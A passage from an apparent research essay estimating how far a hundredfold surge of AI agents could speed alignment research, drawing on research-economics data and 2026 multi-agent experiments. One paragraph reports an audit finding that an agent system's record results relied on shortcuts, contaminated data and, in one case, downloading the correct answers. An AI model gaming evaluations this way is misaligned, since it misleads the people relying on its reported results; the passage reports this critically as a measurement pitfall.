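Because the experiments ran one after another, better judgment saved time that extra copies could not. Suppose serial experiments designed by experts like those in the study take up a tenth of a project, and a hundredfold increase in labor makes the rest go a hundred times as fast. If better judgment cuts the experiments' computing time by a factor of 2.3, the whole project goes 19 times as fast instead of 9.2. Better judgment also gets more out of the same computing power. With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labor would then multiply output by 4.5 instead of 2.

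More thinking might improve that judgment further. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53% more total cost. However, the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. When it had to think more, the model often predicted results and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. Accurate predictions could save computing power, since a researcher who knows the result of an experiment doesn't need to run it. In a separate test, models closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best achievable prediction.

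The results also somewhat support the view that more copies can't make up for a lack of ability. Older models such as OpenAI's o1 often did little more than adjust the settings of their first working solution. Only 21% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-5 improved after the first 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43% for Anthropic's more recent Claude Fable 5.1. If weaker models can't make good use of extra time, extra copies of them may not help much either, though Jaffe and Sherburn did not test this.

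The gains so far look more like faster expert work than a new kind of intelligence. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 final submissions contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so the tasks may not have required such originality. The best human experts still had better judgment in one respect. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

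Most of the tests also gave models a fast and reliable score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Conceptual alignment research rarely has such a score. Researchers must also decide which problems are worth working on, and TasteVal does not measure that ability.

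## What the historical record can say about a hundredfold surge

The models of returns depend on the crowding exponent λ and the difficulty exponent β, which nobody has measured for alignment. Economists have estimated them for fields with long records of research effort and results. If any of those fields had gone through something like a hundredfold surge, its record could show which form of returns to expect.

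### How far and how fast research effort has grown

Bloom and colleagues, who found that chip research had become 18 times as demanding, also studied crops, medicine, individual firms and the American economy as a whole. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They had no good spending figures for individual diseases, so they counted publications or clinical trials instead.

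| Field | Period | Growth in research effort | Growth per year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 4.3% |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Corn (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 7.8% |
| Wheat (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 4.5% |
| Cancer (publications) | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 4.0% |
| Cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 8.5% |
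| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 7.1% |

Results did not speed up to match. Crop yields kept growing by about 1.5% a year, and productivity growth in the whole economy slowed. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

None of these fields grew a hundredfold. A 23-fold increase is about 4.5 doublings, while a hundredfold increase is about 6.6. Intel, a single company, increased its chip research about 350-fold in 43 years. But it did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its engineers could build on a great deal of work done elsewhere. That makes its growth weak evidence about what happens when a whole field expands.

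Research has grown more than a hundredfold before, but over much longer periods than a surge would take. By Chan and colleagues' count, the number of American researchers grew by more than a factor of 100 in seven decades, and science as a whole has grown far more than that since the seventeenth century. At 4.3% a year, research effort takes 16 years to double.

Speed matters because slow growth provides evidence about the effects of a larger stock, but not of a larger flow. American research effort grew 23-fold, close to the 26-fold rise in the stock that a year at m = 100 would bring after past growth of 25% a year. That history therefore provides some evidence on how much harder research gets when the stock rises that far. There is almost no evidence on what happens when a hundred times as many researchers start work at once.

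Fields also differ widely in how quickly research gets harder. Assuming λ = 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 0.2 for chips, 3.4 for the economy and 7.2 for corn seed research. By the formula m^(λ/β), a permanent hundredfold increase in researchers would eventually multiply corn yields by 1.9 and the economy's productivity by 3.9. It would multiply the density of chips by about ten billion, which on a flat chip would require transistors much smaller than atoms. So an exponent that fits forty years of data very well can still predict an impossible result for a hundredfold increase in researchers.

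Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas may get easier to find before they get harder. In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006. If alignment is still in the phase where ideas are getting easier to find, estimates from mature fields are too pessimistic about it.

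### Estimates for AI software

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compiles estimates from fields closer to alignment. It uses r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the effort stock doubles. Efficiency doubles when software needs half the computing power for the same performance. When a field grows steadily, r equals λ/β.

Most of the estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. The last column shows what each would imply if the effort stock grew a hundredfold.

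| Type of software | r | Efficiency after a hundredfold increase in the stock |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 40 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 160 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 630 times |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 1,600 times |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 10 million times |

The estimates are uncertain even within a single field. For image recognition, the middle 90% of them run from 0.8 to 2.4, so a hundredfold increase in research effort could multiply efficiency by anything from 40 to 63,000. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers, which also leaves out any change in their average ability.

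The inputs behind a broader estimate, which covers algorithms in general, also grew less than a hundredfold. Programming jobs rose about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and computer science degrees rose 20- to 25-fold. Forethought compares efficiency gains of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the American software workforce. This gives an r of about 4, which Forethought treats with great caution.

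As with Chan and colleagues' estimates, some of the progress may have come from growing computing power rather than from researchers. Forethought's best guess for AI software is an r between 1 and 4, after allowing for kinds of progress that the efficiency data leave out. Forethought lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which hardware stops growing. The lower range is a judgment about how much hardware mattered, since nobody has data on AI research with constant hardware. With r in that range, a hundredfold increase in the stock would multiply efficiency by between 10 and 10,000.

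### What steady growth leaves open

Better data of the same kind would narrow these ranges but still not determine λ. When a field grows steadily, A grows λ/β times as fast as S, so the two growth rates determine only the ratio of the exponents. Strong crowding with slowly rising difficulty produces the same history as weak crowding with quickly rising difficulty.

Suppose the number of researchers in a field has grown by 3.2% a year and its knowledge by 1%. The ratio of knowledge growth to researcher growth is then about 0.31, which fits λ = 1 with β = 3.2, λ = 0.75 with β = 2.4, and λ = 0.25 with β = 0.8. Now suppose the number of researchers rises a hundredfold and stays there.

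| λ | β | Ordinary progress in the first year | Ordinary progress in ten years | A after ten years | Time until growth is back to 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.2 | 45 years | 109 years | 3.0 times | 31 years |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 24 years | 90 years | 2.4 times | 40 years |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 3 years | 28 years | 1.3 times | 85 years |

λ/β is the same in all three cases, so A reaches about 4.2 times its starting level by the time growth returns to 1%. The historical record doesn't determine how long that takes. For alignment, the time matters most because the research has to be ready before the systems that need it.

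Bloom and colleagues didn't need to solve this problem because they were asking whether each researcher now contributes less to growth than before, and the answer is yes for any plausible λ. They set λ to 1 for their main results and noted that economists don't agree on its value. Some have considered values above 1, which would mean researchers make one another more productive.

We can separate λ from β only if effort changes faster than difficulty can. If this field doubled its researchers within a year, growth would immediately rise from 1% to 2% with λ = 1, to 1.7% with λ = 0.75 and to 1.2% with λ = 0.25. Those differences are small compared with the ordinary swings in productivity. In the American data, growth fell by almost half between the 1930s and the 2000s while research effort kept rising. Some of the measured growth may also have come from businesses moving workers and capital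 to better uses rather than from research.

### Three curves through the same points

So far the example has assumed a power law and asked only about its exponents. Past data may not even show whether returns follow a power law. Let R be a field's effort relative to some starting year, and suppose the field has since quadrupled its effort and raised its output by half. At least three simple curves fit:

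- a logarithm, 1 + 0.25 × log₂R
- a power law, R^0.2925
- a curve with an upper limit of 2, 2 − R^(−0.5)

| Effort (R) | Logarithm | Power law | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 400 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 1.95 |

The curves agree exactly at the start and end of the record and differ by a few percent in between. But a hundredfold increase from R = 4 multiplies output by 2.1 with the logarithm, 3.8 with the power law and only 1.3 with the curve that has an upper limit. On that last curve, the field has already reached three quarters of its maximum output, and its researchers could not tell this from the record.

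A longer record helps, but less than one might hope. Suppose effort had risen 23-fold, as in the American economy, and we adjust the power law and the limited curve to meet the logarithm at R = 23 instead. When effort is five times its starting level, the logarithm gives 1.6, the power law 1.5 and the limited curve 1.8. We could tell these apart with precise measurements, but Bloom and colleagues' estimate of the growth in chip research ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which companies' spending they count and how. A threefold error in R moves the logarithm by 0.4, more than the largest gap between the curves. If effort then rises another hundredfold from R = 23, the logarithm gives 3.8, the power law 6.5 and the limited curve 2.4.

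Averaging many fields would reduce random errors but not errors that all the fields share, such as the omission of early research, which makes effort appear to have grown faster than it did. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this omission by including chip companies that have since disappeared, but they acknowledge that it may still affect their results.

### Sudden increases in funding

Governments have sometimes raised research funding much faster than these long-run averages. The best-documented case is that of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, whose budget rose from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *NIH in the Budget Doldrums*.

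Economists Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) examined the results in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* and found no clear evidence that scientific output had risen. The number of biomedical papers American laboratories published each year grew steadily after 1999, with no obvious jump. Biology and medicine received a larger share of the country's basic research budget but did not produce a larger share of its scientific articles.

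Paper counts can support conflicting conclusions about this period. A researcher in The Scientist's *Is the NIH Budget Saturated?* hoped to show that the money had worked, but found that biomedical papers increased between 1999 and 2004 both in the United States and in countries whose budgets had not doubled. McNally (2012), in her presidential address to the American Society for Clinical Investigation, credited the doubling with "effectively doubling scientific output". She was arguing for research funding, and her evidence was the yearly number of papers on cancer and cardiovascular disease in PubMed, which covers research from around the world.

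The budget doubled but the workforce did not, so the lack of a visible effect doesn't show that λ is close to zero. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the number of senior life-science faculty grew by 13% during those years, and the number of postdoctoral researchers in biology by 18%. Their figures also show that the NIH awarded only 19% more of its main grants for individual scientists in 2003 than in 1998. An 18% increase over five years is about 3.4% a year, which is too slow to count as a surge.

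If research labor rose by 18%, the pace of research should have risen by 18% with λ = 1, 13% with λ = 0.75 and 4% with λ = 0.25. To distinguish these by counting papers, we would need to know how many papers scientists would have published otherwise. Some of the extra money may have gone into salaries, which tend to rise when a funder wants more scientists than it can find. The budget then stopped growing, and by 2007 it bought about 11% less research than at its peak. Laboratories had to cut staff when some new projects had barely begun.

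Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a cleaner study by Jacob and Lefgren, which compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. Winning had only a small effect on how much they published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. This design deals with the problem that better scientists win more grants, but it does not measure crowding, because it compares individuals within the same field. If two winners duplicate each other's work, both publish, and the study counts both sets of papers.

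AI labor would avoid some of what went wrong at the NIH. A company can start more copies of a model without bidding up their wages, and the copies don't need careers after the surge ends. But rapid expansion may still be disruptive. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the increase, expanding in a single year causes ten times as much disruption in total as spreading the same expansion evenly over ten years. A company might have to reorganize its computing clusters, its review process and its division of tasks all at once, and nobody knows how steeply the disruption would rise with the size of the expansion.

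The surge in COVID-19 research was much larger and clearly succeeded, since countries began using vaccines within a year of the disease's appearance. But λ is hard to estimate from it. Effort on this disease began at zero, so the surge factor is infinite if we count only COVID-19 research and far smaller if we count all vaccine research. The vaccine makers also had years of earlier work to build on. And since a vaccine is closer to a threshold problem, its success doesn't show how much less effort would have been enough.

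Some of the delay would have remained even with a hundred times as many scientists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required advance notice.

### Extrapolating to a ten-million-fold increase

Despite these gaps, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the historical exponents to an increase much larger than a hundredfold. It uses λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and 4% yearly growth in the number of researchers to argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. In its conservative scenario, total research effort grows fivefold every year for ten years, or about ten-million-fold. The paper calculates that technology would then be about 50 times as advanced, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary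 progress.

Solving the same equation exactly gives a factor of about 33, or 279 years. The published figure is close to 49, the factor you get by calculating in yearly steps and applying each year's fivefold increase in researchers on the first day. The error doesn't change the main claim, because 279 years is still far more than a century.

The assumed growth in researchers is more questionable. The 4% is rounded from Bloom and colleagues' 4.3%. The paper describes that figure as worldwide, but Bloom and colleagues measured American spending. American technology also draws on foreign research, which has grown faster. Freeman and Van Reenen put the American share of the world's research spending at about 50% in 1970 and 35% in 2003. These shares imply that world spending grew about one percentage point a year faster than American spending, which suggests a figure closer to 5.4%.

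The table compares the two growth rates for different values of λ, with β adjusted each time to fit the same past growth in technology. The last column replaces the paper's scenario with a hundredfold surge that stays constant for the whole decade.

| λ | Ten-million-fold, researchers growing at 4% | Ten-million-fold, researchers growing at 5.4% | Constant hundredfold, researchers growing at 4% |
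|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 310 years | 235 years | 93 years |
| 0.75 | 279 years | 214 years | 78 years |
| 0.5 | 218 years | 173 years | 55 years |
| 0.25 | 86 years | 77 years | 27 years |

The higher growth rate reduces the result by a quarter at most, whereas lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.25 reduces it by about two thirds. Yet λ has the least evidence behind it. The paper takes 0.75 from Bloom and colleagues, who used it only as an example to check that their main results would survive some crowding. It also cites work by Jones and Williams that gives some support for a λ above 0.5. If Jones and Williams are right, and the same value applies to enormous increases, the claim of a century in a decade holds, because it fails only if λ is below about 0.27.

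The larger assumption is that returns follow a power law across a ten-million-fold increase, which is more than 23 doublings. The American record covers only 4.5. Under Trammell's logarithmic alternative, the same increase makes progress only 13 times as fast, and by the paper's own account the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

The paper also allows for research inputs other than thinking, such as laboratories and equipment. Labor accounts for about 70% of American research spending, so the paper assumes that a 1% increase in cognitive labor raises total research effort by 0.7%. A hundredfold increase in labor alone would then make research about 11 times as fast at first, instead of 32. But the 70% share is from a time when researchers are expensive, so it would be a poor guide if labor became a hundred times as plentiful and equipment did not.

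### When a rough fit is good enough

Forethought takes roughly the position that planners need some number, and that a rough fit to history is better than a guess. It describes its equation as "likely good enough to work with" and more plausible than the main alternatives, citing growth in the whole economy and the steady fall in manufacturing costs as production accumulates. It also warns that a mistake in the equation's form could overturn its whole analysis.

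The defense works best when a conclusion has a wide margin for error. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a century of progress in a decade takes about a thousand times today's research effort, and raises this to ten thousand to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Its conservative scenario provides ten million times today's effort. If λ is somewhat lower than the historical guess, the conclusion still holds, even if the exact number of years is wrong.

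Whether a hundredfold surge in alignment research is enough can depend on λ. Suppose alignment has been growing by 25% a year and a laboratory needs five years of ordinary progress within the next year. The surge would produce about 13 years of progress with λ = 1 and 10 years with λ = 0.75, both more than enough, but only 3 years with λ = 0.25. All three values fit a history of steady growth equally well.

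This uncertainty matters little for a small increase in labor. If the field doubled its labor for a year, it would make 1.6, 1.5 or 1.1 years of ordinary progress, depending on λ. A manager deciding whether to hire a few more people can safely use the historical estimate. A laboratory planning a hundredfold surge should work out its plan for several values of λ, and be especially wary of a plan that succeeds only when λ is high.

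The record may also leave out an obstacle that has not mattered yet. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than any difficulty in dividing the work among them. If so, data from that period could fit a power law very well without showing the limit on how many researchers a project can use at once.

A laboratory can test this directly with AI agents, because it can increase their number from ten to a thousand in an afternoon. Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Since every group would start with the same knowledge, differences in their early progress would mainly reflect λ rather than β.

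## What happens when more AI agents work on the same task

Trammell's proposed experiment varies only the number of agents and keeps the working time fixed. If larger groups also worked longer, nobody could tell whether they slowed down because they got in one another's way or because the easy discoveries had run out.

Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same score is more informative than comparing their progress over a fixed period. In a fixed period, a larger group gets further and so meets harder problems sooner, which leaves the effects of crowding and difficulty partly mixed. In the power-law model, A^β rises at a constant rate proportional to S^λ, so the time to reach any given level of A is proportional to 1/S^λ. Neither β nor the unit of measurement affects the comparison. For example, if 16 times as many agents reach a score in a quarter of the time, λ is 0.5.

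In 2026 several research groups ran experiments close to this design in programming, machine learning and mathematics, where a computer can score each attempt. Most of the results are only final scores, but a few include enough timing data to estimate λ.

### Machine-learning contests with up to eight agents

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran one, two, four and eight agents on 30 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. The agents shared a pool of solutions, and each agent repeatedly tried to improve one solution or combine two. The score is a percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entrants that the agents' final model would have beaten.

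| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

If P is the percentile rank after t hours with N agents, the curve they fitted is

P = 100 × g/(g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1).

It explains 98% of the variation in the average scores. The quantity g is the ratio of entrants beaten to entrants not beaten, so g = 3 corresponds to a rank of 75.

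Returns to extra agents are logarithmic and have no limit when measured by g, but P levels off at 100, the score for beating every entrant. Before fitting, Hambardzumyan and colleagues also chose a curve that must approach 100 as the number of agents grows, so a good fit to groups of up to eight is not evidence that a large enough group would beat everyone.

The formula predicts a rank of 86 for 100 agents after 72 hours and 89 for 800, but the real maximum could be much lower. It also predicts that eight agents will score about four points higher than four after 72 hours, but their measured scores are level. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the data can't show whether using more than four agents helps.

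Each agent also had its own graphics processor, so labor and computing power for experiments grew together. A laboratory that added agents without adding processors would probably gain less.

The gains depended on shared solutions and reliable scoring. Eight agents that started each attempt without seeing earlier solutions reached a rank of 65.2 after 72 hours, only slightly above the 63.5 of a single agent that could build on its own work. When the eight agents reported their own scores, using test data they had chosen, their rank stayed at about 56 between 24 and 72 hours. With a fixed, hidden test set, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period.

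On a separate set of 20 research tasks, the same system beat the best published result on 11, but an audit found that five of those results relied on shortcuts or contaminated data. In one case the system had downloaded the correct answers. Counting such results as successes could make the returns to extra labor look high when the additional agents had only found more ways to cheat.

### Reproducing software with up to 1,024 agents

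In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested much larger groups of agents. They gave the agents six hours to rebuild an existing program, such as the document converter pandoc, without Internet access. The score is the percentage of tests the new program passes. No agent was in charge. Each chose a piece of work, told the others about it, and merged the result into a shared codebase.

| Agents | Average of the five hardest programs | pandoc |
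|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

The average pass rate rises unevenly, by about 0.5 percentage points per doubling of agents between one and eight, 2.9 between eight and 32, and 1.1 between 32 and 128. A logarithmic curve and a power law both fit the four averages, typically missing them by a little over one point, so the data don't settle which is right. At 12,800 agents, a hundred times the largest group tested on all five programs, the pass rate would be about 38% on the logarithmic curve and about 43% on the power law.

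On pandoc, returns seem to diminish faster than logarithmically. Each doubling adds 2.4 points up to 128 agents but only 1.4 after that, a drop of 44%. Part of this slowdown comes from the unit. Measured by the ratio of passed to failed tests, as in the Kaggle formula, the gain per doubling drops by only 17%, from 0.075 to 0.062.

Larger groups also organized themselves differently, although all the agents had the same instructions. With 128 agents, some chose reviewers for their experience with similar work. With 1,024, several specialized in combining other agents' contributions. The agents developed some such methods without help, which matters because Trammell expects a shortage of them to limit large groups. The methods may not work as well for research, where it is less clear in advance what needs doing.

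*GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), another experiment on the same benchmark, ProgramBench, increased the total number of work sessions from 100 to 500 but never ran more than five agents at a time. The average score on 50 programs rose from 73.1% to 79.4%, with smaller gains as the number of sessions grew. Since the number of agents working at once stayed about the same, this slowdown reflects the rising difficulty of further progress rather than crowding.

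Their results on mathematical proofs show how a test can create a plateau. With one model, raising the budget from 20 sessions to 160 increased the average number of correct proofs from 23.3 to 29.0 out of 30. A stronger model proved all 30 with 40 sessions, so doubling the budget to 80 could not raise the score. The agents might have been able to solve harder problems, but the test contained none.

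### A hundred agents, alone or in teams

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to Trammell's design. The researchers gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including exploiting a flaw in a web browser and speeding up code for graphics processors. They compared up to 100 agents working alone, counting only the best result, with agents that shared their findings on a forum.

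When agents work independently, returns diminish somewhat faster than logarithmically. Compared with a single agent, 20 agents achieved 60 to 94% of the improvement that about 100 agents did, depending on the task, and 50 achieved 81 to 100%. Logarithmic returns would give 65% and 85%.

Wang and colleagues explain this with the same reasoning as Kortum's model of search. Suppose each agent's score is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For large N, the expected best of N scores is approximately

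μ + σ√(2 ln N).

A normal distribution has a thinner tail than the exponential distribution that produces logarithmic returns, so the best score grows more slowly as the number of agents increases. On one task, classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best score is 82 for 100 agents and 98 for 10,000. The first hundredfold increase in agents adds about 30 points, and the second adds only 16.

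Ten agents that shared their findings did much better than one, averaging 79.0 on this task. By the same calculation, the best of ten such teams would score 92 on average. But the best of 1,000 teams would score about 107, above the maximum of 100, so the calculation can't describe a hundredfold increase from ten teams to 1,000 on this task.

Making one team larger worked less well. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64, and on two of them it also did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. Ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8 to 30%. Across all 12 tasks, teams of ten scored an average of 10% higher than independent agents when there were ten agents in total, and 27% higher when there were 100.

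λ therefore depends on how a laboratory organizes its agents. In a single team, going from 64 agents to 100 reduced progress, so λ was negative in that range. Dividing the same 100 agents into small teams avoided most of the problem. Software reproduction kept benefiting from larger groups up to 1,024 agents, perhaps because a large program has many separate parts, and each one that works lets it pass more tests. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, only the single best solution counted.

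Extra agents could also partly substitute for a better model. Wang and colleagues mostly used a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, but also compared it with OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Several teams of ten Qwen agents cost as much as five Sol agents, and the Qwen teams did better on four of the eight tasks compared. On one of those four, which involved turning a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, eight Qwen teams scored 52.0 and five Sol agents scored 47.9.

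Selecting the best result requires a reliable way to recognize it. Wang and colleagues had an automatic scorer for every task. If reviewers could not tell the best of 100 proposals from the others and picked one at random, its expected score would be the same as a single agent's.

### How much sooner larger groups reach the same score

Zhan and colleagues also recorded scores during their runs. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check, 32 agents by the 60-minute check, and eight agents by the 90-minute check. A single agent was still below 30% after two hours. Going from eight agents to 128 therefore cut the time to reach 30% by about two-thirds, which implies a λ of about 0.4.

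This estimate is rough, because a group could have passed 30% at any time since the previous check. If eight agents took just over an hour and 128 took the full 30 minutes, λ is 0.25. If 128 agents took only ten minutes, λ could be as high as 0.8. A hundredfold increase in agents would make progress about three times as fast in the first case and 40 times as fast in the second.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, found a similar value for much smaller groups. They trained a model to work as an organization with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. Across 12 benchmarks, it reached about the same average score as a single agent using the same number of tokens (units of text a model reads and writes). By their calculations, it took about a third of the time. If all nine agents were working throughout, λ is 0.5. But the result may not apply to models without this training.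 When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same organization, each scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

The Kaggle results imply a higher λ at first. Four agents scored 56.9 after three hours and one agent scored 56.8 after 24 hours, so four times the labor made progress eight times as fast. Taken literally, these scores give a λ of 1.5. But eight agents scored barely higher than four after 24 hours, which implies that λ had fallen close to zero. An error of three points in either score would change these estimates a lot.

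| Experiment | Increase in agents | Time to the same score | Implied λ |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Kaggle contests | 1 to 4 | 24 hours to 3 hours | 1.5 |
| Twelve benchmarks in *Avalon-M1* | 1 to 9 | About one third | 0.5 |
| pandoc | 8 to 128 | About 90 minutes to 30 | 0.4 |

These experiments use different models and tasks, so their λs aren't points on a single curve. Even so, extrapolating from a pilot that goes from one agent to four could badly overestimate the effect of a hundredfold increase. At that scale, a λ of 1.5 would make research a thousand times as fast, while a λ of 0.4 would make it about six times as fast.

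A project may also use fewer agents than it allows. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), a test of programming teams, raising the maximum team size from two to eight increased the average number of agents deployed only from 2.0 to 6.4. Scores improved steadily, but the total time remained about 13 hours. *ENPIRE* (2026), by contrast, found in robotics experiments that adding agents greatly shortened the search for a successful way to control a robot. Each agent had its own robot, so the equipment grew with the workforce, as in the Kaggle experiment.

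### Stalled agents and exhausted problems

Here, a λ above 1 may partly mean that a single agent makes poor use of a long period, whereas it would normally mean that researchers make one another more productive. In Wang and colleagues' network task, one agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. Two agents sharing their work for six hours, the same total labor, did better.

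In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, a study of why agents stall, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with four independent agents that each had a quarter of its budget. The four agents' average best score was 21% higher on a programming contest and 10% higher on another optimization problem. They also reduced the running time of a piece of code by 14%, but using four agents made no difference when the task was to improve the training of a small language model.

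Because the total budget was the same, these gains show the benefit of dividing labor, not of adding more. Much of the 21% probably came from avoiding bad runs. The single agent's three runs varied widely, and its best run was only 5% below the best four-agent run.

As their sessions grew longer, the agents made smaller changes and reasoned less. Tan and colleagues restarted progress by deleting the agents' history and keeping only the best solution so far. From the same stalled position on the programming contest, a team of four that kept its history improved by 1.4% on average. When the team started again without its history, it improved by 9.2% at 62% of the cost, although this gain varied a lot over three runs.

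A plateau can therefore come from how the agents work rather than from the problem. After the team's progress flattened, a fresh start was enough to make more discoveries, though an observer might have concluded that the easy ones had run out. This also makes a measured λ harder to interpret. If a laboratory improved its individual agents so that they no longer stalled, adding more agents would appear to help less, even though the laboratory would be progressing faster.

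Sharing findings among agents can help or hurt. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared four agents working independently with four that shared their experience while writing code for graphics processors. Sharing made the final code faster in five of seven comparisons, but 13% and 31% slower in the other two. When the agents that shared experience also had specialized roles, they did better than independent agents in all seven. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat any runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

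Sharing can hurt partly because the agents start to pursue the same ideas. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a law for how many of N agents contribute independent evidence, with two parameters that a small pilot can estimate. Extra agents keep adding evidence if one of these parameters is positive, but the number of independent contributions has a hard ceiling if it is close to zero. A laboratory could use such a law to decide whether to add more copies of an agent or train more varied agents.

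But a pilot can detect only the problems that arise at its own scale. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a pilot that stopped at a team of 64 would have missed the decline that appeared by the time teams reached 100. A lab that wants to know whether 10,000 agents can work together will probably have to try groups of thousands.

### Ten thousand agents on one mathematical problem

In mathematics, AI companies have already used thousands of agents at once. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water and air, can break down in finite time when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to produce the proof. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent.

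OpenAI's announcement provides almost no evidence about λ because it describes only a success with 10,000 agents. To learn about returns, we would also need to know how 100 or 1,000 agents would have done in the same 88 hours. Since the task is close to a threshold problem, a much smaller group might have succeeded a little later or not at all. The count may also leave out some of the labor, because Zarov and colleagues describe the 10,000 as the group that produced the final proof.

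The agents may have benefited from earlier human work too. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the same approach for about a year with AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They posted proofs for two related systems of equations the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts he had given its agent. Gusev and Bernal Neira do not try to settle the dispute. It matters for estimating returns because a group that starts from a nearly complete approach needs much less labor than one that has to invent it.

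Much smaller groups have also produced major results. In August, Anthropic reported that its model had proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the line where all of them lie if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The previous best was about 42%. The model coordinated about 60 agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics, compared with 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes. If the two counts are comparable, the Navier–Stokes effort used about 4,000 times as many tokens. But the problems and the models were different, so this does not show that 60 agents could have solved Navier–Stokes or that 10,000 would have got further with the zeta function.

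OpenAI then used the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on many other problems. In October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts, many of them with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even if every manuscript is correct, we can learn little about returns from their number alone. To estimate λ, we would need to know how much labor went into each problem, how many attempts failed, and how results changed with the number of agents.

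Verification is slower than production even when a computer does part of the work. Translating the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and checking it there took another 17 hours. Mathematicians then had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim, and they had not finished reviewing the 166-page report by late September. Verification of the zeta result is further along because an independent proof by a different method gives the same bounds.

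Gusev and Bernal Neira saw the same imbalance in their own work. They gave groups of agents broad research topics in five areas of optimization and physical science, supplied no scientific ideas, and within weeks had more results than they could check. They found no major scientific error in the part they had reviewed, but estimated that a full review would take months. With a hundred times as many agents, they would have had far more results to check in the same amount of time.

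Mathematics is an unusually favorable case because the proof checker Lean can verify an argument without anyone having to judge whether the result matters. Many alignment questions have no such check. If 10,000 agents each proposed a reason to trust a new AI system, people would still have to decide which reasons were good, and the agents might all make the same mistaken assumption.

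## What automated alignment researchers have achieved so far

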